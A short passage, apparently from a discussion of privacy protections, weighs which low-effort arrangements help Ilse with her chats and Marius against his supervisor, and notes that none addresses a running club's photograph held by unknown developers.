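The arrangements that require the least effort from people mostly remove personal obstacles. That is enough for Ilse's chats, since nobody will punish her for refusing. Marius also needs protection from his supervisor, which a translation or a browser setting can't provide, so a works council or a non-profit that can act without naming him would help him more. None of these arrangements does much about the running club's photograph, because neither Ilse nor anyone acting for her knows which developers have it.
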